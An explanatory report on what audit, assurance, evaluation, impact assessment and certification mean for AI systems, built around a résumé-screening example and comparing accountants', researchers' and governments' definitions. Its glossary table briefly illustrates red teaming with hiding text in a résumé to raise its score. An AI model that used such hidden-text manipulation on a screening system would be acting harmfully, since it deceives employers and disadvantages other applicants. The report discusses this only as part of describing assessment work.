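# Audit, assurance, evaluation and impact assessment of AI systems: what the terms mean and which tool suits which goal

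## Where the words audit, assurance, evaluation and impact assessment come from

Audit, assurance, evaluation and impact assessment are ways of examining an artificial intelligence (AI) system and reporting the results. Laws, contracts and company pledges call for all of them, often as if they were one activity. The terms came to AI from separate fields, including accounting, discrimination research, environmental policy and software engineering. Each field had its own reason for examining things, and those reasons still affect what people get when they order "an audit".

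Suppose an employer is thinking of buying software that reads résumés, scores each applicant and passes the top scorers to a recruiter. The employer's lawyer asks whether using it would be lawful. The head of recruitment asks whether the people it scores highly can do the job. A trade union representative asks whom it might hurt. The finance director asks whether she can rely on the claims in the vendor's brochure.

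Any of the four might ask for an audit of the tool, but they would need different work. The lawyer needs a check against legal rules, and the head of recruitment needs a measurement. The union representative needs an inquiry into consequences, including unforeseen ones. The finance director needs someone independent to test the vendor's claims. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, uses a similar recruitment example and traces several of the words to the professions they came from.

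### Two histories of the word audit

Audit comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. Romans used the word for official examinations of oral accounts, according to *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), and medieval auditors checked the honesty of people who handled money. The modern profession dates from Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which company directors had to give investors accounts that an auditor had checked. Shareholders had entrusted their money to professional managers and wanted a way to hold them to account. At first, auditors compared past transactions with a fixed baseline. From the 1980s, they also examined a company's processes for risks and advised management on them.

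Accountants then applied the same method to things other than accounts, and the general name for that work is assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) describes an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to reach a conclusion meant to give the people who will rely on it more confidence. The conclusion is about how something measures up against criteria, and the board's examples include a company's greenhouse gas emissions and its compliance with a law. Under this definition, a financial audit is one kind of assurance. A separate international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and national bodies such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022) adopt it. An accountant who examined the hiring tool would probably work under that standard or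 a national equivalent.

Discrimination researchers use the word "audit" differently. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes the audit study as a field experiment, used mainly to detect discrimination where people would give socially acceptable answers to a survey. Accounts of its origins differ a little. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, start with American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document discrimination when no statute forbade it. Riach and Rich (2002), in their survey *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, credit British sociologists with the controlled version. Daniel (1968) sent matched actors to seek homes and jobs in England, and Jowell and Prescott-Clarke introduced written applications the following year. British researchers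 often called the in-person visits "situation tests", while Americans called them "audit tests".

In this method, a researcher picks two testers, one from the majority group and one from the minority, and matches them on everything relevant to the job. They apply for the same vacancy half an hour to an hour apart, and the researcher records what happens to each. Critics objected that nobody could prove that two testers matched, and that testers who expected discrimination might behave in ways that led them to find it. Written applications largely answer both objections, since the researcher controls every word and can publish the letters. But they can only measure discrimination at the first stage of hiring, the invitation to interview.

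In the best-known written test, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). White names therefore drew 50 percent more callbacks. This means African-American names drew a third fewer, so Vecchione and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Black applicants were about 50 percent less likely to get a callback.

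Researchers can run the same experiment on the hiring tool by feeding it paired résumés and comparing the scores. CDEI calls this a bias audit, but it has little in common with an audit of accounts beyond the name. The tester works from outside the company, usually by deception, whereas the accountant depends on the company's cooperation. Mökander also contrasts the professional audit, which serves to produce comfort, with activist audit studies, which aim to expose injustice and provoke a reaction. The experiment also doesn't need a rule, fixed beforehand, on how large a gap in scores is too large, because it only measures the gap.

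### Impact assessment and conformity assessment

The legal form of impact assessment comes from environmental law. President Nixon signed the US National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The act requires federal agencies to write "a detailed statement" on proposals for legislation and on other major actions that significantly affect the human environment. The statement must cover the harm that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead, according to the text in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *National Environmental Policy Act*. The agency must find out and disclose these effects, but the act sets no amount of harm beyond which it must stop.

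Impact assessment has kept two features, its timing and its use of comparison. The International Association for Impact Assessment describes an inquiry that takes place while a proposal can still be changed or abandoned, and defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. For the hiring tool, "without it" means recruiters, who may be prejudiced or tired, reading résumés by hand, so an assessor who counts only the software's mistakes has not measured its impact. Governments later extended the method to equality and data protection. Some policy analysts also use the term for asking afterwards whether a policy worked, which is better called impact evaluation.

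Conformity assessment comes from the trade in manufactured goods. Its vocabulary grew out of a short list of terms for product certification. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, now defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Testing and inspection both count, and the result can be that the requirements are not met.

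People often confuse certification with accreditation. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a statement that the body doing the assessing is competent and impartial. CDEI gives the example of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which accredits the laboratories that test for asbestos. If the vendor showed the employer a certificate for the hiring tool, an accreditation body would have examined the certifier but might never have seen the tool. If the vendor itself states that its product meets a standard, ISO/IEC call that statement a declaration.

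ISO neither issues certificates nor accredits certifiers. Its *Conformity assessment* page refers readers who want a certificate to outside certifiers. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an international body that oversaw accreditation, closed on 1 January 2026, according to its archived page *What is certification?* (2021). ISO now refers readers to its successor, the Global Accreditation Cooperation. Older certificates may therefore still carry the IAF's name.

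### Evaluation, and what engineers mean by assurance

Evaluation is an everyday term among people who test software and train models, and it was not established by a statute. The closest formal definition is ISO/IEC's definition of testing, the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object by a set procedure. In machine learning, the usual procedure is to run a model on examples that were not used to train it and count its errors.

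Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them could do it well. A screening tool shortlists 25 people, 15 of whom are among the able 20. Its precision, the share of its picks that were right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of able applicants it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. It also correctly rejected 70 people, so 85 of its 100 decisions were right, an accuracy of 85%. A tool that rejected everyone would have an accuracy of 80%. The head of recruitment still has to decide whether these results are good enough. Researchers increasingly break such figures down by group, and some call the result an audit, although Vecchione and colleagues point out that a model performing worse for one group is a different problem from the discriminatory treatment that audit studies measure.

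Engineers use the word assurance in their own sense. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes AI assurance as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed. NTIA took the phrase from MITRE, a research organisation, but it originally comes from international software assurance standards. MITRE describes assurance as a process that runs through a system's whole life, whereas an accountant's assurance engagement ends with a report.

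In safety engineering, auditors study the organisation as well as the machine because, as Mökander notes, most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than from a broken part. For example, a recruiter who treats a hiring tool's score as final could do harm even if the software passed every test.

### The five elements, applied to the hiring tool

Accountants have defined most precisely what an examination needs before others can rely on it. The IAASB lists five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report with a conclusion. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (CDEI, 2021) applied this list to AI.

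The three parties are the practitioner who carries out the examination, the responsible party who answers for what is examined, and the intended users of the report. For the hiring tool, these could be an audit firm, the vendor and the employer. The vendor may also use the report, but it cannot be the only user. Two of the parties can belong to the same organisation. *The five elements*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives the example of managers who answer for an operation and a board that wants assurance about it. An employer's board might want such assurance once its own recruiters were running the tool.

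The subject matter has to be identifiable and possible to measure consistently. Version 3 of the tool, as this employer used it to screen warehouse applicants from January to June, would be specific enough. "The tool" is too loose, because the vendor updates it and each customer sets its own cut-off score. Accountants also separate the subject matter from the information about it, which here is the vendor's published figures. In an attestation engagement, the vendor measures the subject matter and the practitioner checks the result for material error, while in a direct engagement the practitioner measures it. The finance director wants to know whether the brochure is true, and is therefore asking for attestation.

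Criteria cause the most trouble. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners in similar circumstances to much the same answer. The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations", so "The tool must be fair" is not a suitable criterion. Two auditors could check and agree on "Among equally qualified applicants, the tool invites women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart", though this may still be incomplete because it ignores disability, age and race. A practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable can narrow the work to an aspect that has suitable criteria, or help find others. Failing that, the client can ask for work that is not assurance, such as consulting. An auditor might therefore decline to report on whether the tool is fair but agree to report on invitation rates, and the employer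 should recognise that this answers a narrower question.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. Accountants generally trust outside sources more than inside ones, and direct observation more than asking people. For the hiring tool, rerunning the software on a sample of real applications gives better evidence than interviewing the vendor's engineers.

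The process ends with a written conclusion that gives either reasonable assurance or a weaker level called limited assurance. The conclusion covers only the period examined, so a favourable report on January to June doesn't apply to the version the vendor releases in July.

An impact assessment has some of the elements on this list: a subject matter, evidence and usually a report. It often lacks an independent practitioner, because the organisation that runs a programme commonly assesses it too. More importantly, it lacks settled criteria, so it cannot reach the kind of conclusion an accountant does. The union representative wants to learn which effects matter, and nobody can set a pass mark for an effect before knowing what it is. An auditor can still check the assessment process, for instance whether the employer consulted the people it had promised to, and CDEI allows for this kind of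 assurance.

A benchmark test, meaning a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, falls short of assurance in other ways. It has a clear subject matter and plenty of evidence, but often the developer runs it alone, with no separate practitioner and no particular user in mind. It also produces a score rather than a conclusion. Confusingly, accountants define criteria as "benchmarks". An auditor could use the test's scoring rule to confirm that the vendor had reported its score correctly, but not to judge whether the score is good enough for choosing among job applicants. Accountants have a similar product, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports factual findings without a conclusion. IAASB tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on such work, but AI developers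 follow no such rule.

### Working definitions

The working definitions below give each word one meaning for the rest of this report, though many laws and papers use the same words differently. This report uses the customary name "bias audit" even where nobody has set a criterion and the work is strictly an evaluation.

| Term | Working definition | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The thing under examination: a model, a deployed system, a process, an organisation or a claim | Version 3 of the tool, as this employer uses it |
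| Criteria | The benchmarks, rules or thresholds against which an examiner judges the subject matter | A maximum gap between women's and men's invitation rates |
| Audit | An examination of a subject matter against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion | A firm reports whether the gap stayed below the maximum |
| Compliance audit | An audit of whether a system or organisation meets a law, standard or policy | The lawyer's question |
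| Bias audit | A test of a system's inputs and outputs for unjustified differences between groups | Paired résumés that differ only in the name |
| Assurance | Measuring, evaluating and communicating evidence about a system so that others can decide how far to trust it; audit is one form | The finance director's question |
| Evaluation | A measurement of what a model or system does or can do; it yields findings, and a verdict only when someone adds criteria | Precision of 60%, recall of 75% |
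| Red teaming | Adversarial probing of a system to find harmful outputs or weaknesses | Hiding text in a résumé to raise its score |
| Impact assessment | An inquiry, usually before deployment, into how a system may affect people and society | The union representative's question |
| Impact evaluation | A study, after deployment, of the effects a system has had | Who got jobs in the first year, compared with hiring by hand |
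| Conformity assessment | A demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements | Test results showing that the tool meets a technical standard |
| Certification | An independent body's attestation that something or someone meets a standard | A certificate for the tool |
| Accreditation | An attestation that an assessing body is competent | Recognition of the body that certified the tool |
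| Bounded harm | A harm known in advance that has an agreed measure and an agreed line between acceptable and not | Unequal invitation rates, where a rule sets the limit |
| Open-ended harm | A harm whose form, measure or acceptable level is not settled before the inquiry begins | Good candidates who stop applying because software reads the résumés |
| Level of assurance | How much confidence a conclusion claims, given the evidence behind it | "In our opinion the figures are correct" against "we found nothing to suggest they are wrong" |

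## How the same words are used differently for AI

Researchers, governments and audit firms define audit, assurance and evaluation for AI in conflicting ways, and people who use these terms in public statements rarely specify which definition they mean. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies would hire auditors to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Monitoring is continuous, whereas an accountant's conclusion covers only the period examined, so readers can't tell from the announcement alone what these auditors will do.

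### Definitions from researchers and auditors

The strictest definition comes from ForHumanity, a charity that drafts audit rules for AI systems. *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021) treats audit as "a specialized subset of Assurance". In both, a certified, independent practitioner works on behalf of the public, writes a report for the public and is liable for false statements. But an auditor needs published rules from a third party that are "binary", meaning that the auditor can say conclusively whether the company complies. An example is "Every recruiter must complete the training course", as opposed to "recruiters should understand the tool". Assurance can use softer guidelines, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

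Carrier and Brown also say that an auditor may take no payment from the company except the audit fee, and ForHumanity's licences bar a firm from auditing and advising the same client within 12 months. Carrier and Brown call work done for the company's own benefit assessment or consulting. An assessor can teach staff and suggest fixes, but makes no public claim of compliance and so carries no liability comparable to an auditor's. They concluded that most examinations of AI up to 2021 were at best assessments or consulting by these standards, whatever their label.

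ForHumanity certifies practitioners and licenses auditors, and Brown runs BABL AI, an AI company that has developed auditing procedures, so both had something to gain from a strict definition. Carrier and Brown present their definition as an adaptation of an established scheme, but it doesn't quite match accountants' usage. International accounting standards separate the audit of accounts from other assurance by subject matter, not by whether the rules are binary.

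Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also place audit inside assurance, but they divide the two differently. For them, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and finds fault. Assurance covers both the outcomes and the processes behind them, continues throughout the system's life and helps the organisation improve. They chose the word "assurance" partly because they wanted companies to see the work as constructive and potentially voluntary. Their framework, which they tried on two real systems, ends with recommendations to the organisation. Carrier and Brown would treat these recommendations as a sign of assessment or consulting.

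Kim and colleagues say that their distinction follows business accounting. That is doubtful, since financial auditors examine processes too.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use the word audit much more widely, for any independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, as long as the aim is accountability. The expectations can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that flags a hiring process when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. Independence means only that the examiners work separately from the engineers who built the system, so a company's own employees can qualify. The definition excludes papers that discuss fairness in the abstract, and experiments on models that the researchers built themselves.

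Using this definition, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, including work whose authors had not called it an audit. They found that only some audits led to the outcomes their authors wanted, such as a product recall or a change of company policy.

Mökander accepts both a narrow and a broad sense of auditing. In narrow auditing, the auditor feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs, which outsiders can often do without the company's permission. In broad auditing, the auditor examines how the company develops its systems and manages quality. This can reveal why a system discriminates, for example because the developers trained it on unrepresentative data. Mökander wants auditors to combine the two, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their "assurance" is roughly this combination.

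*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that requires the most access. It applies to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. Under this definition, third parties verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors examine the whole company, including systems that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence they justify.

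They also define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation running it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. In their usage, assessment covers either or both, and an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party. "Assessment" is therefore the general term here, whereas Carrier and Brown use it for a service with less independence than an audit.

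### Definitions from governments

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, process, product or organisation, which in the case of AI is its trustworthiness. The guide covers risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification, which can use mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement. The trade union representative's inquiry into the hiring tool would therefore count as assurance, although an accountant would not call it that because it lacks settled criteria.

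The guide is not entirely consistent on this point. It recommends qualitative methods where uncertainty is high, but also warns that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

BCS, the British professional body for computing, still uses nearly the same definition in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, which announces a group that will help develop an assurance profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes auditing as one specialism within that future profession. It also gives the example of a "technical audit" that involves testing a model's performance, which many engineers would call evaluation.

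In the United States, NTIA defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance, process or both "against transparent criteria". It notes that organisations can audit their own systems, but reserves the word for independent evaluations. It considers an audit broader than a conformity assessment, because an auditor may look beyond a list of specified requirements.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) tried to align the two sides' vocabularies, starting with 65 terms. It defines evaluation as determining how far something "meets its specified criteria". For "auditability", the initial European entry described a system's ability to undergo assessment, while the American one described the process of assessing whether something fulfils its requirements, which is closer to a definition of audit. The final text kept the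 European entry.

*The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a glossary from the US standards agency NIST, is still in beta, and NIST promises to release a final version later.

| Source | What the word covers | What the examiner judges against | Who may do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Brown | Audit: a check of compliance, with a report written for the public | Published third-party rules with a yes-or-no answer | A certified, independent practitioner who is liable for false statements |
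| Kim and colleagues | Audit: outcomes, mostly after deployment. Assurance: outcomes and processes, throughout a system's life | Predefined standards or best practices | Insiders or outsiders for an audit; preferably outsiders for assurance |
| Birhane and colleagues | Audit: an assessment of a specific target for the purpose of accountability | Any stated expectations, vague or exact | Anyone separate from the engineering team |
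| Mökander | Audit: outputs (narrow) or development and management (broad) | A law, an organisation's own values or policies, or a technical benchmark | Insiders or outsiders with operational independence |
| Brundage and colleagues | Frontier AI audit: a company's claims, systems and practices | The claims themselves, company policies, regulations and industry best practice | Independent experts with access to non-public information |
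| UK government | Assurance: measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness | Standards and benchmarks where they exist | Developers, users of the system or third parties |
| NTIA | Audit: performance, process or both | Transparent criteria | Independent evaluators |
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | Evaluation: how far something meets criteria | Specified criteria | Anyone; the definition sets no condition |

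### One piece of work, several names

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool pays an outside firm to interview its engineers, check how they test new versions, run sample applications and recommend improvements. Kim and colleagues would call this assurance, and Mökander would call it auditing, in both senses. Carrier and Brown would call it assessment or consulting, because the firm is advising its client. If the aim was accountability, Birhane and colleagues would call it an internal audit, even though the firm is external.

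Suppose a university researcher sends paired résumés to a résumé-scoring tool and publishes the gap in scores to put pressure on the vendor. Birhane and colleagues would call this an external audit. Kim and colleagues could accept it as an audit if the researcher set a standard first. Carrier and Brown would not, because the researcher applied no pass-or-fail rule and was not certified. The work would also not meet the standard that Brundage and colleagues set for frontier companies, because the researcher saw only public information.

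"Internal" and "external" are especially easy to misread. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe audits by a company's own team as internal and audits by outside parties, including professional audit firms, as external. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor with a contractual relationship to the audit target as internal. They even include the auditors of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, whom the act calls "independent auditors".

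The two definitions of "evaluation" differ on whether a score alone is enough. Suppose testers find that the hiring tool has a precision of 60%. Brundage and colleagues would already call this an evaluation. Under the EU-U.S. definition, it is only a test until the testers compare the 60% with a required figure. So "the model passed an evaluation" in one document and "we evaluated the model" in another don't necessarily mean that both teams had a pass mark.

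### Which words companies use

The best evidence on everyday usage comes from Britain, where the government commissioned a study of how businesses understood its vocabulary. For *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders who worked with AI in human resources, finance, and connected and autonomous vehicles.

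The survey asked which term people preferred for the processes that ensure AI works and is used as intended. Only 10% chose "AI assurance", the government's term. "AI governance" came first with 30%, followed by "AI quality assurance" with 20% and "AI risk management" with 13%. Large organisations were more likely than small and medium-sized ones to prefer "AI governance" (34% compared with 24%). One interviewee at a bank found "AI assurance" unclear and "too woolly", and preferred a term that mentioned risk.

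Half of the respondents said that audit, assessment and assurance had different meanings. Those who explained the differences tended to see an audit as a formal, external check of compliance with high-level principles, and testing as a check of performance, mostly before release. Assessment was a broader and perhaps vaguer term. These distinctions fit poorly with Kim and colleagues' use of "audit", which they associate with outcomes, and with Mökander's "narrow auditing", which consists largely of testing.

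Respondents were more likely to recognise techniques that they had met elsewhere in business. While 98% were familiar with risk assessment and 94% with compliance audit, only 62% were familiar with bias audit, 61% with conformity assessment and 35% with red teaming. Even so, only 44% of leaders were comfortable demonstrating that their organisation complied with UK regulations. Half cited limited understanding of assurance techniques as a reason for discomfort, and 26% named the lack of clear definitions in the UK as a barrier to understanding.

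The study covers only managers in one country, not auditors or the public. Nobody seems to have repeated it, so it cannot show whether usage is becoming more consistent. The complaint continued in 2025, when the accounting firm EY and the accountants' body ACCA listed unclear objectives and ambiguous terminology among the problems with AI assessments, according to Accountancy Age's *EY and ACCA urge stronger AI checks to bridge trust gaps* (2025).

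### Audit-washing

The confusion does the most damage when readers trust a weak check as much as a strong one. Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company exploits this misplaced trust.

Suppose the vendor pays a consultant to run 500 pairs of résumés through the tool, with each pair differing only in the applicant's name. The scores barely differ, and the vendor prints "independently audited for fairness" on its brochure. The vendor can defend the phrase under some definitions, because the consultant did not build the tool and did look for unfair differences. But the employer's finance director, who knows audits from company accounts, assumes that the auditor chose the tests, applied a recognised rule and would be liable for a false report. In fact the vendor chose the tests, there was no rule, and the contract limits the consultant's liability to the vendor. Nobody checked for discrimination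 by age or disability, or tested the cut-off score that this employer uses.

A rival vendor could pay ten times as much for a thorough examination and print the same phrase. Brundage and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, in which responsible developers bear higher costs than less cautious ones that make similar claims. Auditors face the same problem. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion article by a practising auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the White House's agreement with AI companies, which relies on independent assessments. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. That is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make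 the argument wrong.

The UK government's roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and says the quality of their goods and services is "currently unclear". It cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A research review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), draws on Birhane and colleagues to conclude that work labelled as an AI audit often lacks independent oversight. These findings make audit-washing plausible, but they don't measure how often a label has misled a buyer.

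Honest buyers can also order the wrong service when these terms are used loosely. A company that wants help fixing its hiring tool may ask for an audit and get a verdict without advice, because an auditor who follows ForHumanity's rules cannot also act as the company's consultant.

### Is this just a young field?

Mökander thinks some looseness in the terms is inevitable, because AI auditing moves fast and draws on many disciplines. Settling the definitions too early could also do harm. When the UK government considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use, it worried that certificates might suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist. If everyone adopted Carrier and Brown's definition, then when an outside researcher exposed a discriminatory product, the company might dismiss the work as "not an audit".

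If the definitions differed mainly because the field is young, though, they should converge as it matures, and to some extent they have. Carrier and Brown, Kim and colleagues, NTIA and the UK government all treat audit as a part of assurance or a tool for it. Most definitions of audit also require criteria to judge against and some separation between the examiner and the builder.

There has been little progress on what to examine, how firm the criteria must be and who counts as independent. Vecchione and colleagues complained in 2021 that the meaning of "audit" had become ambiguous, and *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* quoted that complaint in August 2026 as still true.

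The field's mix of disciplines explains more of the disagreement than its youth does, since accountants and discrimination researchers each keep their own sense of "audit". But even people in the same discipline disagree. Birhane's co-author Steed and all of Kim's team worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and both papers are about holding organisations responsible for AI. They use the words differently because Birhane and colleagues want consequences for companies, while Kim and colleagues want companies to cooperate and improve, and more time will not remove that difference.

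The defence of loose terms works for research papers, where authors can define a word and then describe what they did, but not for a brochure, a contract or a public pledge, where the reader may see only the word. Mökander concedes much of this when he adds that without a shared understanding of auditing, people will struggle to verify a claim that someone has audited a system.

### Six questions to ask of any label

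A reader can get round the problem by ignoring the label and asking six questions about the work.

1. What did they examine? Look for a named version, a place and a period. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of Proctorio, a commercial product, in which the auditors tested OpenCV, the open-source software that it builds on. Such a test can be informative, but the finished product may behave differently.
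2. Against what? It could be a law, a numerical limit or the company's own claim, or nothing at all if the examiners only measured a difference.
3. With what evidence? Examiners who ran the system on real cases learned something different from those who read its documentation or interviewed its makers. The number of cases matters, and so does who selected them.
4. By whom? Find out who chose and paid the examiners, and whether they also advise the company. "Independent", "internal" and "external" do not settle this.
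5. For whom? A report for the company's managers may leave out what a buyer or regulator needs. Check who received the full version and who is entitled to rely on it.
6. What did they conclude? A score, a list of recommendations and an opinion on compliance support different claims. Compare the examiners' own words with the company's summary of them.

It helps to replace the label with a sentence that states the answers. "Independently audited for fairness" becomes "a consultant paid by the vendor compared scores for 500 pairs of résumés with different names and told the vendor the gap was small". If the vendor cannot supply the answers, the employer should treat the label as advertising.

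### The questions applied to the COMPAS study

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. One of their first examples is the American news organisation ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

ProPublica's reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. They did not examine the software's code or how its vendor, Northpointe, had developed it. They had no contract with Northpointe, and they wrote for the public.

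They concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

The second question is the weak point, because the reporters had no law or standard specifying which error rates had to be equal. Northpointe replied with a different criterion, that a given score should mean the same thing for both groups. The tool looked much better on that measure. Of the defendants it rated medium or high risk, about 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures can be calculated from the same records, but they support opposite conclusions.

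The study therefore doesn't fit the definition that Verma and colleagues had just given, and Carrier and Brown would not call it an audit either. It does fit Birhane and colleagues' definition and the UK government's description of a bias audit. In one respect it was stronger than many commercial audits, because the reporters neither took the vendor's money nor needed its permission. A court in Broward County could have relied on the error rates, but it would have had to decide which kind of equality it wanted before calling the tool unfair.

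## Choosing a tool by the goal it has to serve

The six questions help a reader work out what a completed examination amounted to. Someone commissioning a new one should first decide what it is for. Bogen (2025) argues for this approach in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation. Bogen thinks debates over the definitions of auditing, red teaming and impact assessment can distract people from what the work should achieve. Once they have stated a goal, they can judge whether a method is likely to reach it.

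People order red teaming, for example, for different reasons. Some want to discover harms that nobody has foreseen, which requires a varied group of testers who are free to choose what to try. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard holds, and may do better with specialists and a fixed procedure. A company that orders red teaming without deciding which of these goals it has may get security specialists looking for social harms outside their expertise.

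Anyone who asks for an "audit" must similarly choose which kind they need. A report showing that a vendor follows a voluntary standard may be useless to someone preparing a discrimination claim, who needs evidence that the tool's results violated a legal standard.

### CDT's four goals

Bogen groups the goals that researchers, advocates, companies and lawmakers have proposed under four verbs: inform, evaluate, communicate and change.

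One goal is to inform, which means finding out what a system does and what could go wrong. The developers of one healthcare AI system worked with social scientists to study what happened when a hospital adopted it. They had no fixed list of effects to look for, and they learned how much the system relied on nurses to interpret its recommendations and pass them on.

Bogen uses "evaluate" to mean judging whether a system, a safeguard or a company's practice is good enough. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, an assessor may check whether the developer of a high-risk system has kept adequate technical records. Measurement without such a judgment belongs under "inform".

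Communicating means making a system and its effects understandable to other people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The auditors calculate an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A buyer can use these ratios to compare two tools quickly.

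When the goal is change, the tool has to get someone to behave differently. Gender Shades measured how often commercial systems misjudged a person's gender from a photograph, and compared the error rates by gender and skin tone. The researchers credit this approach with prompting three major providers to substantially reduce the gaps between groups.

The categories overlap, so they work better as questions to ask a client than as a strict classification. Bogen lists "stimulate public pressure" under both "change" and "communicate", and includes prompting a company to redesign its system under "evaluate". In the hiring example, the union representative wants to be informed, the lawyer and the head of recruitment want a verdict, and the finance director wants the vendor to communicate something she can rely on. None of them has yet said who should act if the findings are bad.

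AI developers and public interest advocates also tend to have different goals. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, says that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a developer's expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes them as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Bogen says that public interest advocates also want audits to help regulators prevent or remedy harm. Both groups can therefore welcome the same evaluation but later disagree about whether it succeeded.

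### Which tool suits which goal

Bogen matches goals to the breadth of an inquiry, from an open search for harms to a single measurement. The table below applies similar reasoning to seven common tools. Its ratings are judgements, made on the assumption that the work is done competently.

| Tool | Inform | Evaluate | Communicate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Strong: can find effects that nobody has listed | Weak: nobody has agreed a pass mark | Medium: explains effects in ordinary language, if the organisation publishes it | Medium: the plan can still change, but its owner usually decides |
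| Impact evaluation | Strong: shows what happened to real people | Strong: shows whether a safeguard worked, given a fair comparison | Medium: easy to grasp, but may apply to only one setting | Medium: proof of harm is persuasive, but it comes after the harm |
| Red teaming | Strong: one successful attack proves that a weakness exists | Medium: can test a named safeguard if testers define failure first | Weak: outsiders can't tell a safe system from a poor search, and details may help attackers | Medium: engineers can fix a flaw they can reproduce, but may not have to |
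| Benchmark evaluation | Medium: measures known properties and misses others | Medium: needs a threshold, and a test that resembles real use | Strong: scores are easy to compare, though also easy to over-read | Weak: nobody has to act on a score |
| Bias audit | Medium: sizes a known gap but may miss other discrimination | Strong where a rule sets the largest acceptable gap, otherwise weak | Strong: a few figures show who fares worse | Medium: can support a legal claim or a news story |
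| Compliance audit | Weak: covers only what the rules mention | Strong: the criteria exist before the work begins | Medium: gives a clear opinion, but readers need to know the rules | Strong where an authority can punish failure, otherwise weak |
| Certification | Weak: a certificate leaves out most of what the assessor learned | Medium: depends on how demanding and relevant the standard is | Strong: a buyer can check a certificate quickly | Strong where buyers or laws insist on it, otherwise weak |

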